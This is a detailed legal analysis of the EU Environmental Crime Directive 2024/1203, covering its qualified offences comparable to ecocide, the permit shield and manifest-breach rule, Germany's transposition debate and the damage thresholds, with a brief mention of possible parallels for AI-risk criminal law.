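# Offences comparable to ecocide in the EU Environmental Crime Directive, and what they suggest for criminal law on AI risk

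## The directive and how the EU makes criminal law

Directive (EU) 2024/1203 is the European Union's law on environmental crime. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where ministers from the national governments sit, signed it on 11 April 2024 to replace a weaker directive from 2008. It lists conduct that EU countries must punish as a crime when it is unlawful and intentional. The list includes discharges into water, handling of waste and trade in protected species. If one of these "base" offences does vast and lasting damage to the environment, the countries must treat it as a "qualified" offence and punish it more severely.

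Article 3(3) of *Directive (EU) 2024/1203 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) sets out that damage, in the consolidated text on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database. A base offence becomes a qualified one if it destroys an ecosystem of considerable size or environmental value, or a habitat within a protected site. Damage short of destruction is enough if it is widespread and substantial, and either irreversible or long-lasting. The same test applies to damage to the quality of air, soil or water.

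The directive refers to ecocide in recital 21, one of the numbered statements in the preamble that explain the articles but create no duties of their own. The version that the European Parliament (2024) approved lists widespread pollution, industrial accidents and large forest fires as examples of catastrophic results, and adds that qualified offences "can encompass conduct comparable to 'ecocide'". Ecocide is a proposed international crime of causing the most serious environmental destruction, and some states already have a national version.

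The same approach, making the breach of an existing rule a more serious crime when it causes a catastrophe, could in principle apply to catastrophic risks from AI. How far it could apply depends partly on the limits the EU treaties set on EU criminal law, which also explain much of how the directive is designed.

### Minimum rules and national courts

A directive binds EU member states to a result but lets them choose the form and methods. Each country must therefore write the required rules into its own law by a deadline, a step called transposition. A regulation, the EU's other main kind of law, applies directly. The transposition deadline for this directive was 21 May 2026, and Agence Europe's *Protection of environment through criminal law* describes the directive as applicable from that date.

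The EU has no general criminal code and no court of its own that tries polluters. National police, prosecutors and judges handle these cases under national law. The Court of Justice of the EU has held since 1987 that a directive cannot by itself create or aggravate anyone's criminal liability. If a company director severely damages an estuary in a country that has missed the deadline for putting the directive into national law, the prosecutor there can charge only offences that national law already contains. The European Commission, the EU's executive, may help with cross-border cases, but under recital 63 it does not investigate or prosecute individual cases.

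Article 1 of the directive describes its contents as "minimum rules". Under this approach, called minimum harmonisation, national law must meet the EU standard and may go beyond it. A state may add further environmental offences under Article 3(5) and, according to recital 12, may make public bodies criminally liable, although the directive does not cover them. The same approach applies to prison terms. For qualified offences, the directive requires a maximum term of at least eight years. A national parliament may therefore set the maximum at eight years or higher, but not at six, and the directive does not require judges to sentence anyone to eight years.

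One difficulty with legislating in this way is that national criminal laws differ in their basic concepts. The directive largely leaves these alone. Courts are to interpret intention, serious negligence and attempt under national law, and a state that does not recognise the criminal liability of companies may use non-criminal penalties against them. The case for legislating is that pollution crosses borders, and so do the people who profit from it. The legislators argued in recital 73 that states acting separately could not sufficiently achieve common definitions and dissuasive penalties. They also judged, in recital 4, that existing penalties had failed to secure compliance with EU environmental law, and that criminal penalties convey more social disapproval than administrative ones.

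### Article 83 and its conditions

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power. Its power to define crimes and penalties comes mainly from Article 83 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). The article provides two grounds for a criminal-law directive, and a brake that applies to both.

Paragraph 1 covers a closed list of areas of particularly serious crime with a cross-border dimension: terrorism, trafficking in human beings and sexual exploitation of women and children, drug trafficking, arms trafficking, money laundering, corruption, counterfeiting of means of payment, computer crime and organised crime. Environmental crime is not on the list. The Council can add an area in response to developments in crime, but only if every government agrees and Parliament consents. It added the violation of EU sanctions in November 2022, in the first year of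 Russia's full-scale war against Ukraine.

Paragraph 2 applies to any area in which the Union has adopted harmonisation measures, rather than to a fixed list. If the approximation of national criminal laws (bringing them closer together) proves "essential" to implementing the Union's policy in that area effectively, a directive may set minimum rules on offences and sanctions. The legislators must follow the same procedure they used to adopt the harmonisation measures. For most environmental law this is the ordinary legislative procedure, in which the Commission proposes, Parliament votes by majority, and the Council decides by qualified majority, so no single government holds a veto.

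The environmental crime directive rests on paragraph 2. That power exists to make the EU's environmental policy work, so the directive's crimes are based on breaches of environmental rules. *A Critical Evaluation of the New EU Environmental Crime Directive 2024/1203*, an article in the journal eucrim, finds that all the listed offences remain dependent on other EU environmental law, and attributes this to the choice of legal basis. The EU has to start from a policy it has already harmonised, whereas a legislature with general criminal powers could simply forbid the destruction of ecosystems.

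The brake is in paragraph 3. If a government considers that a draft would affect fundamental aspects of its criminal justice system, it can ask for the draft to go to the European Council, the body of heads of state or government, and the legislative procedure stops. If the leaders reach consensus within four months, the draft returns to the Council and the procedure resumes. If they do not, a group of at least nine states may go ahead among themselves on the basis of the draft. This gives an outvoted government some protection without letting it block the others permanently. The environmental crime directive was adopted without any government using the brake.

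### Why the 2008 directive contained no figures

Article 83 dates from the Lisbon Treaty, which took effect on 1 December 2009. Before then, the European Community made environmental law, largely by majority vote, while the member states' governments handled cooperation in criminal matters, acting unanimously through instruments called framework decisions. It was unclear which procedure applied to a law on environmental crime, and the EU institutions took the dispute to court.

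In 2003 the Council adopted a framework decision on environmental crime. The Commission challenged it, and the Court of Justice annulled it in September 2005. The Court held that criminal law generally lay outside the Community's powers, but that the Community could require member states to use criminal penalties where these were essential to combating serious environmental offences. In October 2007 the Court annulled a second framework decision, on pollution from ships, and held that the Community could not decide the type or level of the criminal penalties it required.

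Under those two judgments, the drafters of the 2008 directive could require states to punish nine kinds of conduct with "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" penalties, but could not set the level of those penalties. According to *A Critical Evaluation of the New EU Environmental Crime Directive 2024/1203*, the 2008 directive therefore does not specify the penalties for people or companies. States could claim to comply whether their maximum sentences were short or long.

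The Lisbon Treaty merged the EU's pillars and gave the Union an express power over "sanctions" as well as offences. Article 83(2) keeps the "essential" test from the 2005 judgment but drops the 2007 limit on setting penalties. Without the power over sanctions, the EU could not have required a heavier prison term for the gravest environmental damage, and a qualified offence would have had little point.

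### How the qualified offence entered the text

The Commission published its proposal on 15 December 2021, after an evaluation in 2020 found significant gaps in the old directive (Law Society of Ireland, *Eco-crime directive targets 'lucrative' business*, 2024). The proposal already gave ecocide a minor role. It listed the destruction of an ecosystem as an aggravating circumstance, and a recital explained that this included "cases comparable to ecocide".

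An aggravating circumstance is a fact that allows, but does not require, a judge to pass a heavier sentence for the same crime. A separate offence has its own elements, which the prosecutor must prove, and its own range of penalties. Most of the argument over ecocide in the directive was about whether the gravest damage should be an aggravating circumstance or a separate offence.

When Parliament and the Council negotiate a law, with the Commission present, they use a four-column document. Three columns contain the institutions' opening positions, and the fourth is for the compromise text. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) is the version of 5 May 2023, when the fourth column was still blank. The table below draws on it and adds the final text.

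| | Commission (December 2021) | Council (December 2022) | Parliament (spring 2023) | Directive (April 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of the gravest damage | Aggravating circumstance | Aggravating circumstance, optional if a state provides for another on the list | Offence "of particular gravity", as well as an aggravating circumstance | Qualified offence |
| Underlying conduct | Listed offences | Listed offences | Any unlawful conduct that does the damage | Listed offences |
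| Wording on ecocide in the preamble | "cases comparable to ecocide" | "cases comparable to ecocide" | "covering ecocide" | "conduct comparable to 'ecocide'" |
| Lowest permitted maximum prison term specific to such damage | None | None | Four years | Eight years |

The Council was the most cautious of the three. It kept the Commission's aggravating circumstance but allowed each state to provide for "one or several" of those on the list. A country could have satisfied that version by treating forged documents as aggravating, for example, but not the destruction of ecosystems. The Council also wanted to lower the general prison floors, from six years to five for one group of offences and from four to three for another. The governments settled their position on 9 December 2022, months before Parliament settled its own, so the lack of Council text opposite Parliament's new offence in the table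 does not mean that the Council rejected it.

In Parliament, the Legal Affairs Committee handled the proposal, with Antonius Manders, a Dutch member of the centre-right European People's Party, as rapporteur. Manders produced a first draft report in October 2022 (European Parliament, 2022), and the committee's final report is dated 28 March 2023 (European Parliament, 2023). The final report proposed a much broader set of crimes than the Commission had. Any unlawful conduct that caused or was likely to cause death, serious harm to health or substantial environmental damage would be a crime if committed intentionally or with serious negligence, whether or not it appeared on the list. If the damage was severe and also widespread, long-term or irreversible, states would have to treat the conduct as an offence of particular gravity. This wording is close to a definition of ecocide that a panel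 of legal experts published in 2021.

The Greens claim much of the credit. Greens/EFA's *European Parliament poised to recognize ecocide* (2023), a press release from the group in which the Greens sit, presented the move as the group's own initiative and tied it to the destruction of forests, fields and rivers in Ukraine. After the final vote, in *A victory in the fight against environmental crime*, the group called itself "instrumental" in adding the qualified offences. Parltrack's *336 Amendments of Marie TOUSSAINT related to 2021/0422(COD)* lists the changes that one French Green member proposed, which documents the effort but not how many of the changes survived. A party's account of its own influence also needs some discount, and the eucrim article credits Parliament as a whole. The Greens expected the plenary to approve the position without objections in April 2023, which suggests that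 support extended well beyond their own group.

Even Parliament proposed using the word "ecocide" only in a recital. The accompanying article refers to an offence of particular gravity. Stop Ecocide, which campaigns for an international crime of ecocide, reproduces both passages in *European Parliament proposes including “ecocide” in EU law*.

Negotiations began in May 2023 and ended with a deal at the fourth meeting, on 16 November. They were held in private, so the concessions each side traded are largely guesswork, but comparing the texts shows where each side ended up. Parliament secured a separate offence that every participating state must create. It had wanted this offence to cover "any conduct" and to include serious negligence, but under the final text a qualified offence can arise only from a base offence on the list, and serious negligence is not enough. Parliament would also have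 accepted severe damage that was either widespread or lasting, while the final text requires damage short of destruction to be both.

The final figure for prison terms was eight years, twice what Parliament had asked for. Parliament's mandate set a floor of four years for the new general offence where nobody was killed or hurt, and left the treatment of the gravest cases to national law.

Parliament approved the agreed text on 27 February 2024 by 499 votes to 100, with 23 abstentions. The Council approved it on 26 March, with Germany abstaining. The eucrim article reports 25 delegations in favour in addition to the German abstention, but only 25 states were participating. If no others voted, that count is wrong and the number in favour was probably 24.

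### Which states the directive binds

The directive does not bind Denmark or Ireland. Protocols to the EU treaties exempt both countries from measures on justice and home affairs, and recitals 69 and 70 record that neither took part in adopting the directive. The Irish Green Party still welcomed the Council's vote in its press release *Environmental Crime Directive ‘an important step in the right direction’* (2024).

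*Protocol 21 15 Years On*, a paper from the IIEA, a Dublin policy institute, explains that Ireland's exemption lets it join a directive of this kind case by case. Denmark's exemption gives it no such right. Ireland can join even after the other member states have adopted a law, and it did so with a different measure, Directive 2023/2843. A decision on EUR-Lex refers to a letter of 11 December 2023 in which Ireland asked the Commission to let it take part. Recital 69 leaves Ireland the same option for environmental crime, but Ireland does not appear to have used it.

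Both countries remain under the 2008 directive, because their exemptions do not cover laws that the old European Community made. EU law therefore requires them to punish serious environmental offences, but it sets no minimum for the sentence and does not require them to create a qualified offence.

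## The unlawful act: listed conduct and the limits of a permit

A qualified offence can arise only from a base offence, so a prosecutor who wants the heavier penalty must first prove one of the twenty kinds of conduct listed in Article 3(2) and that it was unlawful. The scale of the damage matters only once both are proved. Someone who ruins a lake by a method not on the list has not committed a qualified offence under the directive, however severe the damage. If a member state adds crimes of its own, the directive does not require it to create qualified versions of them.

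The list is long but fairly easy to follow. The word "unlawful" has caused more argument, mainly because large industrial plants usually operate under a permit.

### Twenty kinds of conduct

Points (a) to (t) of Article 3(2) differ in how much a prosecutor has to prove about harm. The table sorts them by that requirement, using the wording on EUR-Lex.

| What the prosecutor must prove, besides unlawfulness and intention | Points | Example |
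|---|---|---|
| Harm, or conduct likely to cause it | (a) to (e), (i) to (m), (r), and (f) for non-hazardous waste | Discharging pollutants into a river (a) |
| Harm that has occurred | (q) | Significantly degrading a habitat in a protected site |
| More than a negligible quantity | (g), (n), (o), (p), and (f) for hazardous waste | Shipping waste illegally (g) |
| Nothing further | (h), (s), (t) | Scrapping a ship at an unapproved yard (h) |

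Some commentators count 21 offences. *A Critical Evaluation of the New EU Environmental Crime Directive 2024/1203* reaches that number by treating the two parts of point (r), on invasive species, as separate crimes.

Point (a), the general pollution offence, covers releasing materials, substances, energy or ionising radiation into air, soil or water, if the release causes or is likely to cause a person's death or serious injury, or substantial damage to air, soil, water, an ecosystem, animals or plants. The 2008 directive did not include "energy". According to the notes to Germany's transposition bill (Bundestag *Drucksache 21/6133*), recital 15 defines it broadly to include heat, underwater noise, vibration, electromagnetic fields and light. A power station operator who warms a river until the fish die could therefore commit the offence without releasing any chemical.

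The words "likely to cause" mean that a prosecutor need not wait for harm to occur. Under Article 3(7), courts judge likelihood using regulatory facts, such as how far the operator exceeded a legal limit, whether the activity was risky and needed a permit that the operator lacked or ignored, and whether the substance is classified as hazardous. The German government observes in its notes that these facts already bear on whether the conduct was lawful under administrative law. Exceeding a limit by a wide margin may therefore be strong evidence both that the conduct was unlawful and that it was likely to cause harm.

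In *Schriftliche Stellungnahme*, a statement to the Bundestag's legal affairs committee, the Berlin criminal-law professor Heger (2026) defends offences of this type. Heger argues that whether industrial pollution causes provable harm often depends on luck, but a company that saves money by leaving out a filter creates the risk either way and tempts its competitors to do the same. Luck still matters for the qualified offence, which requires actual damage.

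Under point (g), on waste shipments, the prosecutor does not have to show that harm was even likely. An exporter commits the offence by illegally shipping more than a negligible quantity of waste. Several shipments that appear to be linked count as one, so splitting a load does not avoid the threshold. Courts can judge the quantity by the number of items, the margin over a legal limit, the conservation status of a species or the cost of restoring the environment. Points (n) and (o), on killing and trading protected species, also exempt negligible quantities, as does point (p), on commodities such as soya or timber sold in breach of the EU's deforestation rules. Breaking the rules on ship recycling, or on trade in gases that damage the ozone layer or warm the climate, is enough for an offence, with no threshold for harm or quantity.

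All of these can in principle become qualified offences, but some fit the definition badly, because Article 3(3) requires that the listed conduct "causes" the damage. If a trader sells soya from land that was already cleared, it is hard to see how the sale caused the clearing.

Point (b) applies to someone who puts a product on the market in breach of an environmental requirement, when several people's use of the product causes or is likely to cause the kinds of harm in point (a). The criminal lawyers Petzsche and Bohn (2026), in *Das Reformgesetz zum Umweltstrafrecht*, give its German nickname as the "Dieselgate clause", after the scandal over Volkswagen diesel cars whose software cut emissions during official tests but not on the road. One such car adds very little to a city's air pollution, and its driver usually believes it is legal. As Heger points out, a court could not convict even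 the driver of an unregistered car for its emissions, because one car emits too little and the driver is not answerable for what other people's cars emit. Point (b) counts the emissions from all the cars together and holds the seller responsible for them.

The seller must have broken a rule that protects the environment. A breach of rules on workers' health and safety would not count, according to the German notes on recital 17. The wording of national law can narrow the offence further. Germany's bill mentions sellers expressly only in its crime of air pollution, because the government believes that the existing crimes of water and soil pollution already cover them. Heger fears that courts may infer from this that the other two crimes exclude sellers. A cosmetics company whose microplastics reach the sea through its customers' drains would then escape liability.

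### What the list leaves out

*A Critical Evaluation of the New EU Environmental Crime Directive 2024/1203* identifies four notable omissions: illegal fishing, fraud in the EU's carbon markets, illegal trade in genetically modified organisms and their release, and causing forest fires. Some of these omissions matter more than others for the qualified offence.

O'Meara (2025) notes in *The European Union, Environmental Crime and Ecocide* that other EU laws, including a 2008 regulation, deal with illegal fishing. Those laws do not make it a base offence, however. If a trawler crew wrecks a reef inside a protected site, a prosecutor can still use point (q), which covers "any conduct" that significantly degrades such a habitat. Outside protected sites, there may be no applicable base offence. Carbon-market fraud is a smaller gap for this purpose, because it weakens climate policy as a whole and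 would rarely destroy an identifiable ecosystem.

The strangest omission is forest fires, which recital 21 lists among its examples of catastrophic results. The directive would cover an arsonist only under another point, most plausibly point (q) if the fire burned a protected site.

### When listed conduct is unlawful

Under Article 3(1), conduct is unlawful only if it breaches EU law that serves one of the Union's environmental objectives, or a national law or official decision that gives effect to such EU law. Those objectives, set out in Article 191(1) TFEU, are broad and include protecting the environment and human health, using natural resources prudently and promoting international action against climate change.

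The official decision is often a permit. An operator who exceeds the discharge limit in a permit that gives effect to EU industrial-emissions law acts unlawfully. Breaking a contract, or a planning rule with no basis in EU environmental law, does not make conduct unlawful under the directive, though a state may choose to punish it. The directive does not cover damage caused without breaking a relevant rule, however reckless the person was. The main international proposal on ecocide differs on this point.

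The annexes to the 2008 directive contained a fixed list of 69 pieces of environmental legislation and three more under the Euratom treaty on nuclear energy. The legislators could have updated the annexes as they passed new laws but never did, according to *A Critical Evaluation of the New EU Environmental Crime Directive 2024/1203*. The new definition has no annex, so a breach of a later environmental law can also make conduct unlawful. But many of the twenty points refer to particular laws, which limits this flexibility. For instance, the mercury offence in point (d) depends on a breach of the EU's 2017 mercury regulation.

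### The permit shield

Environmental criminal law depends on administrative law, the rules and decisions through which public authorities regulate activities. According to the notes in the Bundestag paper, an operator generally commits no environmental crime if a permit covers the activity, or if the activity needs no permit and breaks no other rule, even when real damage follows. Petzsche and Bohn conclude that the criminal law mainly punishes disobedience to the authorities rather than pollution itself.

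This dependence makes sense because every industrial society tolerates some pollution, and somebody has to decide how much. In Heger's view, only environmental law and the authorities that apply it can sensibly settle how people use and share air, water and soil. A criminal court that looks at one discharge after the event is badly placed to do so. Permits also give operators certainty, since a manager who has read the permit knows what the company may release.

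Critics call the result a "permit shield". An authority may set a limit too loosely, or leave it unchanged for decades, and criminal law then gives an operator who meets it no reason to do better. The environmental lawyer Faure (2024) explains in *The Creation of an Autonomous Environmental Crime* that under the 2008 directive, nobody could incur criminal liability while they kept to the conditions of a permit.

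### When a permit no longer protects

Under the 2024 directive, a permit does not protect the operator if the operator obtained it by fraud, corruption, extortion or coercion, or if it is "in manifest breach of relevant substantive ...".

The rule on fraud and corruption is the less controversial, because a person who bribes an official has little claim to rely on the permit that results. Since 1994, German criminal law has similarly treated the holder of such a permit as having none, although the permit generally remains valid under administrative law until the authority withdraws it. The practical difficulty is proof, and Faure doubts that prosecutors will be able to establish fraud in many cases.

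The rule on manifest breach can also affect an applicant who behaved honestly. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not contain it. According to Faure, it entered the text after intense debate in Parliament and during the negotiations with the Council. Recital 10 limits the rule to obvious and substantial breaches and excludes breaches of procedural requirements or of minor elements of the permit.

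To see how the rule would work, suppose that a metal-plating factory discharges waste water into a river. EU rules allow at most 0.1 milligrams of a toxic metal per litre, but the regional authority gives the factory a permit for 10 milligrams, without any justification that the rules recognise. The company paid no bribe and told no lies. It never exceeds 10 milligrams, but over several years its discharges kill most of the life in the river downstream.

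The discharge fits point (a). Under the 2008 directive, the permit would have ended the case. Now the prosecutor can argue that the permit itself breaks the law. The emission limit is a substantive requirement, and the permit allows a hundred times that limit, which anyone can see by comparing the two figures. If the court agrees, the discharge was unlawful even though the company obeyed its permit. If the damage also reaches the threshold in Article 3(3) and the managers acted with the necessary intention, it is a qualified offence.

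Small changes to the facts would reverse that result. If the authority had set the correct limit but skipped a public consultation, the defect would be procedural and the permit would protect the company. If it had set the limit at 0.11 milligrams, the breach would hardly be substantial.

An old permit is harder to judge. Suppose 10 milligrams was lawful when the authority issued the permit in 1995, but EU legislators later tightened the limit. Petzsche and Bohn think the rule covers permits that have fallen completely behind current law and technology. The wording supports them, because the test is whether the permit "is" in manifest breach, not whether it was when the authority granted it. However, new EU standards often give existing plants time to adapt, and the old limit may still be lawful until that time runs out.

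Article 3(1) does not specify to whom the breach must be obvious. A specialist in the regulator's office might immediately see a breach that the manager of a small company would miss. Petzsche and Bohn would deal with this by limiting liability to people who positively know of the manifest breach, excluding those who merely accept that there might be one and those who are grossly negligent. This would protect honest managers but also give companies a reason not to check their permits too closely.

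Point (e) raises another difficulty because it covers construction and similar projects that a developer carries out "without a development consent". A developer with a manifestly unlawful consent acts unlawfully under Article 3(1) but still has a consent, so it is doubtful whether point (e) applies. A national legislature could close the gap by treating the holder of such a consent as having none, as German law already does where the holder obtained it by bribery or threats.

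### Whether this is an autonomous crime

Faure calls the rule on manifest breach "revolutionary" for most member states because it allows for an autonomous environmental crime. By this Faure means a crime that no longer requires a violation of administrative provisions, and to which compliance with them is no longer a defence. In the abstract of a longer article, *The EU Environmental Crime Directive 2024* (2024), Faure goes further, writing that the directive has "de facto created autonomous environmental crimes".

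The text of Article 3(1) supports only part of that claim. Criminal liability no longer depends on a breach of the permit, but it still depends on a breach of environmental law, because the permit must conflict with "relevant substantive legal requirements", and those are administrative rules. In the example, the prosecutor succeeds because EU rules set a limit of 0.1 milligrams. If there had been no limit for that metal and no other rule protecting the river, the permit would not have breached any requirement, and there would have been no conviction even though the river died. The prosecutor might rely on a general duty, such as the duty in EU water law to prevent rivers from deteriorating, but it is harder to show that a permit obviously breaches so broad a duty. A fully autonomous crime would punish the destruction of the river whether or not it breached an administrative rule.

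The directive's crimes are therefore better described as independent of the permit but still dependent on environmental law, as their legal basis in Article 83(2) TFEU would suggest.

Faure's detailed account is more cautious than the word "revolutionary" suggests. Faure says the rule establishes "the possibility to introduce" an autonomous crime, for use only in exceptional circumstances, and is to some extent only a first step. Faure's main reservation is about the legality principle, which requires the law to define a crime clearly enough for people to know in advance what it forbids. Faure considers the directive's terms too vague for states simply to copy into national law. This concern is especially strong here because the accused may have done exactly what a public authority allowed.

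One argument for the rule, made by Petzsche and Bohn, is that it brings criminal law closer to the case law of the European Court of Human Rights. They cite judgments such as *Fadeyeva v. Russia*, in which the Court found a violation even though the polluter was complying with a permit. The argument has some force, but those judgments concern what a state owes to people living near the pollution, not whether a manager who followed the permit deserves a criminal conviction.

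O'Meara notes that views on Faure's claim differ and that much depends on how each state implements the rule on defective permits. O'Meara also suggests that this rule could matter more in practice to authorities and permit-holders than the provision on conduct comparable to ecocide. That seems plausible, because environmental catastrophes are rare and the rule applies to base offences of any size.

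### The German dispute over void permits

Germany's government decided it did not need to write the rule on manifest breach into its criminal code. The notes in the Bundestag paper rely instead on section 44(1) of the Administrative Procedure Act, which makes an official decision void if it has a particularly serious defect that is obvious on a reasonable view of all the circumstances. A void permit has no legal effect, so its holder acts without one. On this reasoning, the plating factory never had a valid permit for its discharges, and the ordinary crime of water pollution applies.

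The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's state governments, disagreed on 12 June 2026. In its opinion, included in the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Strafrechts* (2026), it asked the legislature to consider adding the directive's words to section 330d of the criminal code, which already contains the rule on permits obtained by bribery or threats. The Bundesrat argued that people should be able to see from the criminal code whether they are committing a crime, without having to study EU directives and an administrative statute that the code does not mention. It also considered the directive's wording broader than section 44(1), because a permit can manifestly breach substantive law without being void.

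German administrative law recognises permits that are unlawful but valid, which remain in force until the authority withdraws them or a court annuls them. The dispute is whether some of these permits are flawed enough to meet the directive's test. If a court decided that the plating factory's permit was obviously and substantially unlawful but not void, the permit would still protect the company in Germany, even though the directive requires the company's conduct to be a crime.

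How often that would happen depends on how strictly judges apply section 44. Heger describes nearly fifty years of case law in which the administrative courts have been reluctant, for good reasons, to declare decisions void. The courts could now interpret the section more generously to satisfy the directive, but Heger warns, as do Petzsche and Bohn, that the same words might then mean one thing for permits in environmental prosecutions and another for every other official decision. Heger proposes adding the directive's wording to the existing rule in section 330d, putting it in a new item beside that rule, or adding a special provision to section 44 for permits relevant to environmental crime. Petzsche and Bohn would accept any of the three.

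According to Petzsche and Bohn, Kubiciel, another expert who gave the committee a statement, defends the government's approach and sees no problem in reading section 44 differently in different fields. They doubt that the Commission would take Germany to court over this point alone. The bill was still before parliament when they wrote in July 2026.

The critics have the better case on the wording. A "particularly serious" defect is a higher threshold than the "substantial" breach in recital 10, and the courts' reluctance has kept it high in practice. Relying on judges to lower it is also risky, because a directive cannot by itself create or aggravate criminal liability. A defendant could object that the court had stretched an administrative statute to convict.

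Express wording in the criminal code would remove that objection, but the vagueness that worries Faure would remain. The Bundesrat complained in the same Bundestag paper that copying phrases from the directive brings undefined terms into German criminal law, contrary to the constitutional requirement of certainty. Petzsche and Bohn expect the courts to resolve such problems case by case. A legislature could help the courts by specifying, for example, that a permit is in manifest breach if it allows emissions far above a binding EU limit. This would give companies a clear warning in cases like the plating factory's, but it would not help where the law protects a river or habitat without setting a numerical limit.

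## The catastrophic result: how much damage, and must it have happened?

Once a prosecutor has proved a base offence, whether it is also a qualified offence depends on the damage. In the metal-plating example, likely damage to the river is enough for the base offence, but the qualified offence requires actual damage of the kind Article 3(3) describes.

### Destruction, or damage that is both wide and lasting

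Destruction of an ecosystem of considerable size or environmental value, or of a protected habitat, is enough, with no further condition about area or duration. Any lesser damage to them must be widespread and substantial, and also either irreversible or long-lasting. Damage to the quality of air, soil or water must always meet those criteria. The environmental lawyer Sina (2026), in *Die EU-Umweltstrafrechtsrichtlinie*, paraphrases the provision as if destroying the quality of air, soil or water were a separate route, but the text on EUR-Lex uses "destruction" only for ecosystems and habitats.

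The combined test excludes much environmental damage. Smoke from a burning warehouse may pollute the air over a whole city, but the damage does not last if the wind clears the smoke within days. A leaking tank may ruin the soil under a petrol station for a century, but that damage is not widespread.

Protected habitats, on the other hand, have no size requirement. The directive defines them through the EU's two main nature laws, the Birds Directive and the Habitats Directive, whose sites form a network called Natura 2000. A national park that exists only under national law does not count. Suppose a developer bulldozes a two-hectare orchid meadow, the only one in a Natura 2000 site. If the site was designated for that kind of meadow, the developer has destroyed a habitat within a protected site and, on the article's wording, has met the threshold. Few people would call this a catastrophe of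 the sort recital 21 describes. A court could use the recital to read "destruction" narrowly, but the article itself offers little support for that reading.

### Terms the directive leaves open

The directive defines "ecosystem" and "habitat within a protected site". It gives some guidance on "substantial" and none on the other terms that set the threshold. Sina singles out "long-lasting" and "widespread" as indeterminate.

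Under Article 3(6), courts deciding whether damage is "substantial" must consider at least one of four factors, where relevant: the condition of the environment beforehand, how long the damage lasts, its extent, and whether it is reversible. The previous condition can count in either direction. A polluted river has less left to lose, but its last mussel bed may matter more because so little is left.

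Article 3(6) applies to certain base offences and does not mention Article 3(3). Courts will probably give "substantial" the same meaning in Article 3(3) as in those offences, but then "widespread" and "irreversible" add very little when damage is substantial because it is extensive and permanent. The German government avoids this overlap by giving each term a separate meaning. The table shows its readings, taken from the notes to its transposition bill in the Bundestag paper.

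| Term | Guidance in the directive | German government's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction | None | Complete annihilation of the substance of the ecosystem or habitat |
| Widespread | None | Damage to large parts of the ecosystem or habitat |
| Substantial | Four factors, for certain base offences | Severity of the damage, as distinct from its area |
| Irreversible | None | Damage that nobody can ever remove |
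| Long-lasting | None | Damage that persists for many years or decades |

The reading of "widespread" is relative because it compares the damaged part with the whole, so damage to most of a small marsh would be widespread. The German version of the directive uses *großflächig*, "over a large area", which suggests an absolute measure. By that measure, even destroying a small protected habitat could hardly count as widespread damage. The government considers *großflächig* a poor fit for ecosystems, air and water, and its bill uses *weitreichend*, "far-reaching", instead.

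The notes define "long-lasting" more strictly than the bill does. The bill requires damage that nobody can remove until after "a period of several years", which in ordinary German could mean three or four. The threshold in the notes is many years or decades, long enough for the damage to resemble a temporary destruction. The reason given is the catastrophic character of the offence in recital 21. A court might apply the shorter period from the statute or the longer one from the notes.

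Under both the bill and the notes, the test depends on when the damage *can* be removed, so it requires a prediction. This helps prosecutors, who cannot wait decades to see whether a lake recovers and must rely on experts' forecasts. It also means a successful clean-up may keep a case below the threshold. The directive does not settle whether courts should count recovery with human help or only the recovery that would have happened without it.

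In the German bill, the criminal code provision requires damage to be both widespread and substantial, but the proposed section 69(6) of the Federal Nature Conservation Act, on offences against protected species, covers damage to ecosystems and habitats that is widespread *or* substantial. The "or" is probably a drafting slip, since the neighbouring clause on water, soil and air uses "and". If it became law, the threshold for killing protected animals would be lower than for poisoning a river. The directive would allow this stricter rule.

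The Court of Justice, not national courts, will have the final say on what these terms mean. Heger points out that provisions implementing the directive raise questions of EU law, and that national courts of last instance must refer any doubts about their interpretation to the Court of Justice. Until it rules, "long-lasting" could mean five years in one country and thirty in another.

### How small can an ecosystem be?

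Article 2 defines an ecosystem as a dynamic complex of plants, animals, fungi, microorganisms and their non-living surroundings that interact as a functional unit. It adds that the term "includes habitat types, habitats of species and species populations".

This addition has two possible meanings. It may widen the definition, so that a single population counts as an ecosystem. A polluter who wiped out the last colony of a rare mussel would then have destroyed an ecosystem of considerable environmental value, even if the rest of the river survived. The German government instead reads the phrase as requiring the complex to contain several habitat types, habitats and populations, and therefore to be of a certain size. The English wording fits the wider reading at least as well.

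The German bill also narrows the definition by requiring a functional unit "of at least medium size". The government relies on recital 13, under which a beehive, an anthill or a tree stump is too small to be an ecosystem. The government's notes add examples such as a wet hollow in a deciduous wood and a mossy dead tree.

In *Stellungnahme zum aktuellen Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Strafrechts*, a statement to the Bundestag's legal affairs committee for the conservation group WWF, Cyriacks (2026) objects that the limit departs from the directive. Many natural units are larger than a tree stump but smaller than "medium". Cyriacks's example is small peat bogs, which matter for the climate because they store carbon. Cyriacks would copy the directive's definition into the code and keep any remark about tiny units in the notes, because courts tend to read vague terms in criminal law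 in the accused's favour.

Heger objects that the definition is hard to follow and uses terms that courts have not yet narrowed down. The notes add to the confusion by explaining "at least medium size" as a way to exclude "very small" units. This explanation is unnecessary if the law covers only medium and large ecosystems, and "medium" is the wrong word if the law excludes only very small ones. Heger suggests a clearer definition, or a reference to the EU regulation on nature restoration, from which the wording derives.

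The limit could narrow the qualified offence. Article 3(3) covers ecosystems of considerable size *or* environmental value, so a small but valuable bog can qualify. If national law does not count a small bog as an ecosystem, the court will not consider its value. The habitat rule would still protect a bog inside a suitable Natura 2000 site, but not one outside. Cyriacks has the stronger position on this point because recital 13 supports excluding tree stumps, but not everything below medium size.

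### Serious damage below the threshold

Some damage is too serious for an ordinary sentence but does not meet the threshold in Article 3(3). Article 8(a) of the directive treats it as an aggravating circumstance if the offence destroyed an ecosystem or caused it substantial damage that is irreversible or long-lasting. The damage need not be widespread, and the ecosystem need not be of considerable size or value.

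Suppose a farmer unlawfully drains an ordinary fen of three hectares, and it never recovers. If a court found that the fen was neither large nor valuable enough for Article 3(3), Article 8(a) could still justify a heavier sentence for the base offence. It could also justify one if the farmer acted with serious negligence, which is not enough for a qualified offence.

This middle tier is weaker than it looks. As under the Council's draft, a state may leave out damage to ecosystems if it provides for another of the eight circumstances in Article 8. Article 8(a) also does not mention the quality of air, soil or water. The last sentence of Article 8 excludes Article 8(a) for qualified offences, so a judge cannot count the same damage twice.

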